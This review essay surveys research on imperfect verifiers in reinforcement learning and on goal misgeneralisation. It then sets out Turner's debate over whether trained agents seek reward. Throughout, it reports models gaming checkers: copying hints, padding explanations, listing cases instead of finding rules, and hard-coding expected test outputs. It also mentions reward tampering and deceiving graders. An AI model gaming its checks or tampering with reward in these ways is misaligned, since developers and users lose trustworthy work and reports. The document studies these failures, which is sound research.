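Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that real test suites accept the same wrong program every time it appears, so an agent is consistently rewarded for writing that program. Random verifier errors, by contrast, average out.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such rewards make a model worse. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which they call hacks. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the model is right with probability $p(1-q)$. Training pushes $p$ up. The model nevertheless becomes less accurate whenever

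$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. The left side is the accuracy lost as hacks take over the accepted answers, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more answers overall.

Whether $q$ rises depends on how the model's answers are related inside the model. Write $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ for the average directions in which one would have to adjust the model's parameters to make right answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely. Under idealised training in very small steps, the hacked share grows exactly when

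$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$, so it favours hacks more strongly when they are already more common. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive if the adjustments that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over right answers. If it is negative enough, it stops hacks from becoming more common.

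### Twelve digits and a verifier that reads two

Moya and colleagues then tried this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each question gave six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. With the rule "1 becomes 12, 2 becomes 21", the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. An answer was right only if all twelve digits were correct, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every question also contained a hint with the correct last pair and at least one earlier mistake, so copying the hint earned the same reward as applying the rule correctly.

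Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 answers each. On test questions, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of right answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Hacks rose from 56.2% of accepted answers to 97.8%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. So did a second set of runs that started from a different mixture of examples, in which the share of right answers fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

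The training run looked nearly perfect from the reward alone. Moya and colleagues proved that even a complete record of training can't show whether the accepted answers are right, since the record looks the same either way. The model did better when the researchers checked accepted answers for correctness and used the results to steer training away from hacks. It was then right 97.2% of the time, and still 95.2% when they checked only a quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run.

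The experiment was set up to make hacking easy. The model had already practised copying the hint, and every question included one. The result shows that training can amplify a hack until the model does almost nothing else, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would find a hack unaided.

### When an imperfect checker does little harm

Researchers disagree about how typical such a collapse is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, RLVR tolerates false positives, and any hacking comes from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In the other, RLVR amplifies hacking.

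Moya and colleagues found that accuracy could rise or fall when a verifier rewarded some hacks. In simplified simulations, they started with a verifier that accepted two thirds of answers and varied how many of the accepted ones were hacks. When hacks made up half, accuracy fell throughout. At 30%, it improved for a while and then fell. At 10%, accuracy and reward rose together throughout the simulation. In other runs, they kept the starting acceptance rate and share of hacks the same, and found that changing only the features of the rejected answers could determine whether accuracy eventually fell.

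Zhang's experiment used errors that nobody had planted. MBPP is a widely used collection of short programming tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained ten copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps. Five copies got their reward from the original tests and five from the additional ones, with everything else identical. Zhang then used the additional tests to score all the models on tasks they had not trained on.

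The models trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but scored 0.20 points lower on the new tasks. The upper confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Both groups improved on the original model.

Many of the false positives were good code that failed a faulty additional test, but almost half were programs with real mistakes that still earned a reward. Zhang went through all 2,821 of them, and the share counted as really wrong fell from 69% to 60% and finally to 47.57% as the rules for excusing a program expanded.

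According to Zhang, this did so little damage because training selected errors the model was already making and did not teach it new ones. False positives were at their long-run level from the first steps of training, and the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs. In the task that generated the most false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for the model to settle on. False positives also made up only about 9% of the rewarded answers, compared with more than half at the start of the digit experiment, where one easy trick worked on every question. The two studies differ in many other ways, but this is the pattern one would expect from the simulations of Moya and colleagues.

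Zhang could also predict before training which tasks would produce false positives. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them to give each task a leakiness score. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded answers during training. On leaky tasks, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

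Two other small models gave similar results on where the false positives fell and how many were actually wrong, and the problem did not grow when training was twice as long. These reassuring results may not hold for much larger models or longer runs. Training on weak tests may also have hurt performance on some tasks. On the 47 new tasks with leaky tests, the models trained on weak tests finished 1.60 points behind, but five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and it did not clearly recur in the other two models.

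### Which errors a model learns to exploit

The kind of error a verifier makes is more informative than its error rate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a task in which they could compute the true reward exactly. A computer system allows or blocks requests according to rules, and a language model has to explain each decision by citing the features of the request that led to it. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to work out which features determine each decision. The true reward goes up when the model cites those features and down when it cites others.

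The researchers trained a model with about 4 billion parameters for 150 steps with this exact reward, then trained fresh copies with versions of the reward damaged in specific ways. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The starting model had a true score of 0.731.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training | Result |
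|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 | Improved |
| Rewards citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 | Hacked |
| Rewards citing the needed features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Checks only "allow" or "block" | 0.504 | 0.714 | Stopped learning |
| Cannot tell certain similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 | Improved |

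Neither of the two hacked verifiers penalised irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations with them, in one case citing eight features when only three were relevant. At the end, the first verifier gave a score of 0.940, although the true score had dropped to 0.667. Arunkumar and colleagues call verifiers that score explanations too highly "optimistic".

The verifier that checked only the decision could tell good explanations from bad no better than chance, but the model did not learn to exploit it. Almost every answer contained the right decision and so earned the full reward. In 137 of the 150 steps, the rewards did not differ between answers, so the model had nothing to learn from, and the harm was a lack of improvement. Random errors in reading which features the model had cited weakened the training signal without producing a characteristic hack. The researchers judged that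 versions that mostly ranked explanations correctly, including one that used a language model as the judge, did no harm, although one of the two runs in the last row of the table finished below both runs with the exact reward.

An optimistic error is most dangerous when the model can easily produce more of whatever the verifier over-rewards, such as padding in an explanation. Repeat runs with other settings and another model support the direction of this finding but not its size. The first of the hacked verifiers reduced the model's true reward in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven, but the amount varied, and the researchers tried and failed to explain why.

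Large commercial models show a similar weakness. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explained the direction, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models listed the eastbound trains one by one instead of finding a rule. A verifier that only checks whether each train gets the right label accepts such a list.

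To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. Renaming breaks an answer that lists trains by name, but not a real rule, such as one about red cars. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as not trained with RLVR, produced none. The lists became more common as the problems got harder, with 40 in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. They also became more common with more computation. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some of the lists were written in the form of a general rule.

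Those models differ in much besides RLVR, so the comparison can't show that RLVR was the cause. Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of one model by the same procedure, one with the verifier that checks only labels and the other with the verifier that renames the trains. With the label-only verifier, a gap opened midway through training between the reward the model earned and the reward it would have earned under renaming, and the gap kept widening. It stayed close to zero when the verifier renamed the trains. As one would hope when the problem is gaming, a better specification was enough, and nobody had to restrict what the model could access.

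## What it would take for an agent's goal to be stable

An accurate checker ensures that an agent earns reward only for reaching the goal, but it doesn't determine what the agent will pursue when something changes. The four changes that matter here are meeting new situations, gaining new abilities, facing an outcome that has lost its value, and coming to represent the world differently. An agent can cope with one of these and fail at another, so each needs its own test.

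### New situations

To find out what an agent pursues, a researcher can separate two things that always went together in training and watch which one the agent follows. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

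This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was always correct, but in every training level "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" would have earned the same reward at the same moment, so the reward did not favour learning one goal over the other.

It isn't clear that the agent learned a single wrong goal. It had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the value of each state. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times. Whether a coin was visible had no detectable effect on the critic's estimates. The same reward had trained the critic to give high estimates near the wall and the actor to move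 right.

The experiment is five years old, and its agents were small networks playing one kind of game. Since then, researchers have mostly studied how much extra information would have prevented the mistake. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

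Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original *CoinRun* training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the agent did slightly better only because it avoided monsters and holes. Their own method, a company's proprietary algorithm, compared the training levels with unrewarded footage from 50 new ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. The original rewards did not settle which was intended, so a person looked at two pictures and picked the coin. After more training with that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

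### How often the goal and its stand-in must come apart

A few unusual training levels may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Training never finds a perfect policy, only one close to the best. Suppose training stops once a policy is within 2% of the best possible return, and the cheese in a maze is away from its usual corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 1% of the return, so training could stop with that agent. In general, if the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, some policy within that shortfall pursues the wrong goal.

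In experiments with three grid worlds, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of them until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. Another method used an adversary to choose the training levels, favouring those with the highest regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and what the agent earned. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese has moved, so the adversary keeps choosing them. The strongest version, which was given the best possible return for each level, worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. A version that had to estimate that return did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated world.

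The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, so it would not help if the person watching the plate rewarded the agent for wax apricots.

Training history matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of one shape and colour in a maze, with a reward of 1 for finding it and a penalty of 0.1 per step. Most of the agents then had a second round of training with a new target. The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Each agent's choices were fairly coherent, although nothing in the reward required them to be. When the researchers scored the objects using some of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object it would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

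The agents generalised more by shape than by colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in another maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. The reward did not determine which feature the agents would follow in either case.

Agents also kept goals from the first round of training after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the value of the target object to a fixed level and then stops. In a simplified version, shape and colour count equally and the level is 6. Training on red crosses gives 3 to red and 3 to crosses. If the target then changes to black crosses, crosses are already worth 3, so training adds only 3 more, split equally between shape and colour. Crosses rise to 4.5, black gets 1.5 and red keeps its 3. This agent would choose a red ring over a black one, although its most recent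 training rewarded black. The full model, fitted only to agents with one round of training, also predicted the preferences of agents with two. Brown and Young used a single type of network and trained each agent once, so the details may not carry over to other systems.

### New abilities

In CoinRun, further training with the coin placed at random would correct the agent, because it is still rewarded for reaching the coin. Arbital describes a toy problem in which further training has the opposite effect.

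The environment has variables $E_1, \ldots, E_n$, and the designer wants $E_1$ to be 1, which means there is an apricot on the plate. At first, the designer limits the agent's actions, for example by clipping every output to between 0 and 0.5. Within those limits the agent can change only the first $m$ variables. The others stay at zero, and as long as they do,

$$R_t = E_{1,t}$$

The reward is then exactly right. Later the designer lifts the limit, and the agent can also affect the remaining variables. Some values of those variables produce a reward even when $E_1$ is 0, and these values are easier to bring about than an apricot.

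Suppose an agent with a weak arm can fetch apricots, succeeding eight times in ten, but needs a strong arm to pull the cover off its reward button. While the arm is weak, the agent can earn reward only by fetching. Once the arm is strong, pressing the button earns 1 every time, compared with an average of 0.8 for fetching, so an agent that keeps learning from reward will tend to switch to the button. Turning off learning would prevent this, but Arbital rules out that solution because the agent must use its greater strength to get better at delivering apricots. The test is therefore whether $E_1$ equals 1 more often after the arm becomes strong than before.

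The article suggests expanding the agent's abilities in several stages. In the early stages, the agent gets a second signal whenever it has earned a reward by a fake route. The designer then turns that signal off and expands the agent's abilities again, to see whether it has learned to avoid fake routes in general. The agent must also gain the ability to interfere with its camera and, at some point, with the second signal. Otherwise it might pass the test by learning to pursue some reading it cannot fake.

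Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, comments in the article that an agent that succeeds might have learned only to avoid interference that it causes itself. If somebody else tampered with the button, he would expect an agent to be more likely to keep fetching apricots if it had identified the apricot as the cause of its reward. The article argues that current methods would fail the toy problem, but nobody had tested this when it was written.

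### An outcome that loses its worth

A stable goal sometimes requires behaviour to change. Someone who fetches apricots because people want to eat them should stop if the apricots turn out to be mouldy. Psychologists have used this idea since the 1980s to distinguish goals from habits. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the classic test, in which an animal learns to work for a food and researchers then pair the food with an injection that makes the animal ill. If the animal keeps working for the food, they call the behaviour a habit. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, a goal-directed action must respond not only to changes in the value of its outcome but also to changes in whether the action causes that outcome.

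Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran both tests on mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group had two days of practice on the final reward schedule and the other had seven. Before the first test, the mice could drink as much as they liked for 45 minutes. On one day they were given the flavour they had worked for, and on another day the other flavour. Each time, they then had ten minutes with the lever but got no rewards for pressing it. Without rewards, the mice could not have learned during the test that the drink was no longer worth the effort.

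The briefly trained mice pressed much less when they were full of the flavour they had worked for. The mice with more practice showed no detectable difference. In the second test, the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds, and each press delayed it. The mice with more practice pressed more than the briefly trained mice and so got fewer drinks.

A designer could run the same test on an artificial agent by reducing the worth of apricots to 0 without letting the agent fetch any more. An agent that only stores value estimates would keep reaching into the fruit bowl, because its estimate for doing so is still 0.9 and only new experience can lower it. A planner that scores imagined futures with the updated reward function would give an apricot on the plate a score of 0 and stop. Both agents could have had identical records in training. CoinRun is closer to the second test on the mice, since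 the coin was worth the same after it was moved, but running to the end no longer reliably led to it.

Failing a devaluation test is weaker evidence of habit than it seems. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that one must also show that a stimulus triggers the action. Researchers have struggled to reproduce the shift from goal-directed action to habit in people, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce it with more training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that some apparent habits arise because the procedure fails to devalue the outcome. For example, people who are full may still want to earn food for later. When the researchers made one outcome cost money instead, most of their 107 participants adjusted their behavior, whether they had trained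 for one day or three. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Researchers testing an artificial agent would also first have to check that it had registered the change in the outcome's value.

### Means that become ends

Devaluation also helps show whether an agent treats something as an end or only as a means. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but earned a reward only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were now useless.

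There the reward function was right, but the agent learned to pursue the means. A reward function inferred from people's judgements can contain the same mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a common method in which people compare short clips of behaviour and a program infers a reward function that would explain their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, but they also think about what is likely to happen next. They may prefer a clip that ends with an apricot just above the plate, and the inferred function then treats holding an apricot above a plate as rewarding in itself.

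Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how badly this can turn out. In terms of the apricot room, the robot waits for an order, which arrives with probability 0.01 at each step. It then holds an apricot above the plate, for a reward of −1. From there it can keep holding, or put the apricot down, receive a reward of 20 and go back to waiting. A full round takes 102 steps on average. Suppose the learned reward function is right except that it gives +1 for holding instead of −1.

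| What the robot does | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers each apricot | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Holds the first apricot forever | −1 | 1 |

The robot maximises the learned reward by never putting the apricot down, which is the worst it can do by the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this example. They consider a learned reward that is a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the value $V_*$ of each state under the best policy:

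$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

For any share β of value in the mixture, however small, the robot ends up holding the apricot forever if the final reward is large enough and orders are rare enough. If people take future rewards into account when comparing single steps, the method provably learns $V_*$, up to a constant, with unlimited data. More data of the same kind would not help.

This is consistent with the result that designers can safely use value to shape rewards. Shaping gives the agent reward for a change in value, so an agent that stays where it is gains nothing further, whereas the learned reward function rewards it for the same value again at every step.

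The proof covers only one small example, but Marklund and colleagues point to a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. The danger is greatest when the goal is hard to reach repeatedly and the means is easy to repeat. Rewarding only the final success avoids this flaw in the reward function, but an agent can still learn to pursue the means, as the agent with the keys did.

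In all these cases, as with the object that passed for a sandwich, the rewards are consistent with more than one goal. Which one the agent learns depends on its network, its learning algorithm and what it learned earlier.

### A new picture of the world

The last kind of change comes from learning. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, distinguish two ways learning can alter a goal. In motivation drift, what the agent wants changes, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the agent's concepts change, which changes any goal that depends on them. Someone who wants to protect pets might decide that cows are pets and start protecting cows. Agents might also deliberately alter their goals or resist changes to them, but drift can happen without either.

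A simple check is to give the agent the same choices before and after further learning, and also ask it to classify the objects. Its motivation has drifted if it still recognises apricots but now prefers plums, whereas its representation has drifted if it now counts plums as apricots.

Herd and colleagues argue that permanently fixing an agent's goal, the obvious cure for motivation drift, makes representation drift more dangerous, because the fixed goal still refers to concepts that go on changing. If the designer also stops the agent from reinterpreting the goal, the agent can't use its intelligence to work out what the designer meant, and the designer has to spell out everything in advance. People may get some protection from the same looseness that lets their motives drift. Things that help them reach a goal become valuable in themselves, so a Christian who loses their faith may go on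 helping the poor. The maze agents that kept valuing red after their target turned black are a very simple case of the same persistence.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies what happens when an agent replaces its whole model of the world. Its goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain, as when an agent with a goal about the movement of atoms adopts quantum physics. De Blanc's proposal is to find a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and to value each new state by the old states it corresponds to:

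$$U_{\text{new}} = U_{\text{old}} \circ \phi$$

A program looks for maps between the two models, in both directions, that let each model reproduce as accurately as possible the other's predictions of what the agent's actions will do and what its sensors will show.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers the corridor has five. The program matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the new second square would have been worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5, which is much less obviously right.

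The goal carried over so well partly because the agent could see when it was at an end of the corridor. Wax apricots are a harder case. If the old model had one state for "apricot on the plate" and the new one distinguishes real apricots from wax ones, both new states might well map onto the old one and keep its full value, and only the designer knows that the wax one shouldn't. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

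### What the reward secures

A success reward favours the intended goal in new situations only if training includes cases where that goal and its stand-ins call for different behaviour, and includes them often enough that mistakes substantially reduce the agent's reward. It does not protect the goal when the agent gains new abilities. If the agent keeps learning, the reward may even train away a goal it already had. Whether the agent responds when the outcome is no longer worth pursuing depends mainly on how it makes decisions, since the same rewards can train an agent that plans or one that relies on stored values.

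When an agent changes how it represents the world, a goal of getting reward is easier to preserve than the goal its designers intended. De Blanc notes that an agent whose goal is defined by its inputs, such as a high number in its reward channel, avoids the crisis because its possible inputs stay the same however its model of the world changes. A goal about apricots has to be translated into each new model, and past rewards can't show how to translate it when the new model makes distinctions that the reward process never made.

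## Whether trained agents pursue their reward

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces agents that want a high reward for its own sake. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that it mostly won't. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses the reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. In the apricot room, such an agent would rather have the button pressed over an empty plate than deliver an apricot that nobody sees. The definition is about choices, so a reward optimiser might have no explicit idea of reward.

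### What reward does during training

Turner's argument starts from what a training algorithm does with the number. It deals mainly with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. One of the simplest is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $r$, the algorithm changes the network's parameters $w$ by

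$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a\mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely in that state, α is a small step size, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. With a baseline of 0.25, a reward of 1 multiplies that direction by 0.75, while a reward of 0 multiplies it by −0.25, which makes the action less likely. The reward determines how far and in which direction training changes the policy, but the agent does not need to observe the reward.

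The effect of a reward on a network depends on what the network was computing when it acted. Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot acts, its network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the position of its arm, so training strengthens whatever led it from seeing rubbish to grabbing it. This process doesn't create a thought about the button. Training can strengthen a desire for reward only if the agent already chooses some of its actions because it expects them to bring reward.

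Later the robot may learn that pressing the button produces reward. It will then decide whether to press it based on the motives it already has, which concern rubbish. If it presses the button, training will make it press more often, and less rubbish will end up in the bin. A robot that understood this would have a reason to leave the button alone, much as people who don't want to become addicts avoid a drug they expect to enjoy.

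This last step requires an agent with foresight and a fairly settled goal. An agent early in training that presses the button by accident has neither, and training would teach it to press again. To avoid this, Turner proposed keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. The argument therefore depends on designers meeting this condition, which limits what it shows about agents in general.

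Turner also rejected two common arguments for the opposite view. One is that training selects for high reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. But training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

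The other argument relies on theorems that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. These theorems assume that the agent tries every possible action. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, an agent that met this assumption would eventually learn to go there and take it. A real agent that tried everything would destroy itself long before it found the drug.

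Turner's essay makes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that it is not true by definition that an agent wants the reward it is trained on, so we have to study the agent to find out what it wants. The second is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. The CoinRun result is enough to support the first claim, because the agent kept running to the wall when the reward was elsewhere. It provides much less evidence about the second, since a small network that sees only a game screen has little chance to learn that it is being rewarded.

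Turner also argues that a reward does not express how good an outcome is. His main example is reward shaping, which rewards steps that the designer doesn't value in themselves. Abel and Ho's account of what a reward means can allow for shaping, but it describes an agent that perfectly maximises reward, and Turner thinks training may not produce one.

### Agents that plan for reward

The argument is weakest for agents that predict reward and choose their actions based on those predictions. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward across all computable hypotheses about its environment. Turner accepts that AIXI would take over its own reward channel, but he doubts that any practical system resembles it.

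The writer Gwern replied that the exceptions are the important cases, since capable systems plan. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches through possible continuations of a game and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions where the search stops. Gwern argued that with enough searching it would reach the end of every line of play, where the actual result replaces the estimate. On this view, the network provides shortcuts for a search that aims at reward. Go programs of this kind give up territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, because they receive reward for winning but not for the margin. Turner answered that in practice the program's choices depend heavily on the learned estimates, which could track something that merely accompanied reward in the past.

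The Go example shows that search can correct a stand-in for winning, such as territory. It can't show whether AlphaZero prefers reward to winning, because winning and receiving the reward are the same event under the rules, and no move can alter the program's memory. AlphaZero's search applies the scoring rule to imagined positions, like a robot that checks an imagined plate for an apricot. A planner threatens Turner's prediction if it has instead learned to predict the reward signal itself.

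Gwern also argues that an algorithm with no model of reward can train a network that tracks reward closely. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the designer stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one indefinitely. Now suppose the designer trains a network with a memory, feeds it the history of its rewards, and occasionally switches which lever gives the reward. After a switch, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then changes over, even though its parameters are frozen. In effect, it has learned to estimate the probability that a switch has happened.

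So the choice of training algorithm doesn't determine what the trained agent will do. Gwern adds that the reverse also happens, since a designer could replace the second network with a one-line rule that changes levers after enough failures. But reward is the only thing to want in this world, so the example can't show whether an agent pursues reward or uses it as a clue to which lever is the good one.

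### What might favour reward-seeking

Turner's critics also pointed out that reward and task seldom match perfectly. If people rate an agent's work and make predictable mistakes, an agent that works out what the raters will reward scores slightly higher than one that works out how to finish the task. Training would then gradually favour reasoning about the raters. The faulty test suites that accept wrong programs are an example of this mismatch.

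How much a small advantage in reward matters depends on the rest of the training process. For instance, an algorithm that favours simple policies may keep one that earns slightly less reward. A capable agent might also avoid situations in which the task and the reward diverge, so that training doesn't change its goal. That would preserve whatever goal the agent had at the time, including one its designer never intended.

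Breadth of training may matter more. Turner allowed in 2022 that if an agent learns many different tasks, each could strengthen a general habit of seeking reward, while skills specific to one task are strengthened only by that task. *Physics of RL* works this out in a toy model in which a reward-seeking skill competes with rules of thumb for particular environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more skilful and the rule of thumb doesn't improve too fast, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves much faster. With more environments, training has a stronger effect on the reward-seeking skill, provided that the skill transfers well between them. The model assumes that such a skill exists from the start, which Turner had doubted.

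*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* points out that researchers also select for high reward, since they are trying to achieve it and discard learning algorithms that don't. The post predicts that Dreamer, an algorithm whose developers worked hard on performance, would train an agent that seeks cheese in a maze more single-mindedly than the algorithm Langosco and colleagues used in their experiments. Turner replied that this selection by researchers was probably too weak to make the trained policies care about reward. An agent that wants cheese could also score highly, so the predicted result in the maze would not by itself show whether the agent wants cheese or reward.

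The same post describes a thought experiment in which aliens train a captured human to predict text, operating on the person's brain after each mistake. The captive would be unlikely to come to value the aliens' score for its own sake, but might well copy the answers from a note card the instructor had left out, to end the operations sooner. An agent may therefore pursue reward as a means to something else, such as escaping further training. Turner's prediction concerns agents that value reward for its own sake, so it does not rule this out.

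### Language models that already know about reward

By 2025, language models were often writing the expected outputs of tests directly into their programs, and many readers took this as evidence against Turner. He replied in a second essay that they had confused reward gaming, which is meeting a specification in an unintended way, with seeking the reward signal itself, which was the subject of his prediction. He stood by all of his main claims and cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

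That figure is evidence about tampering, but a model could choose every action to get reward without tampering with the reward process. Turner acknowledges that nobody had a reliable test for this, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" while reasoning might mean only that it wants to do well. It could also be repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, or want reward as a means to another goal.

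Turner did withdraw one argument he made in 2022, that a desire for reward would have to form early to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent early in training wouldn't yet know what reward was. People, for example, come to love their friends years before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before any reinforcement learning begins, including descriptions of reward and of AI systems that pursue it. It may already have thoughts about reward when it receives its first reward, and by Turner's account of training, reward can then strengthen them.

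Turner gives two more reasons why he now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022. A model may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always pursue reward, classified itself as a clever AI system, and begun to pursue reward as a result. Language models have also turned out to be easy to steer, so a developer who wanted a reward optimiser could probably get one by asking for it or training for it.

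He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously, and he set out what would prove him wrong. A published result must show a trained system that, given a clear choice between doing the task and getting more reward without doing it, takes the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour must come from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

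A second, stricter prediction is that the behaviour depends on what the model has read about AI. To refute it, someone would also have to show that the behaviour occurs without that influence, for example by repeating the result with a model that never saw such text, or by removing the stereotypes from an existing model and finding that the behaviour persists.

These criteria make the prediction testable, but they also narrow it. A model that works out what its grader likes and supplies it, without tampering with the grader, would not count against Turner's prediction, however often it neglected the user's wishes. OpenAI has reported that reinforcement learning mainly made a model more sensitive to its grader's preferences, which is relevant to reward-seeking in this wider sense. The wider sense may be what matters to someone who relies on the model's work.

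### Reward in people and animals

Both sides of this dispute cite human behavior as evidence. Most of us say we would refuse to spend our lives in a machine that supplied perfect experiences, and we try to avoid addictive drugs. But some people do take the drugs, and Turner himself guessed that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Critics add that the human brain does much besides reinforcement learning, so we may learn little about artificial agents from human behavior.

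It isn't even clear what a person's reward is. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, De Font-Reaulx (2026) describes two competing demands on reward. Because reward drives learning, it has to be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce. It is also supposed to be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve, and people try to achieve some very sophisticated things.

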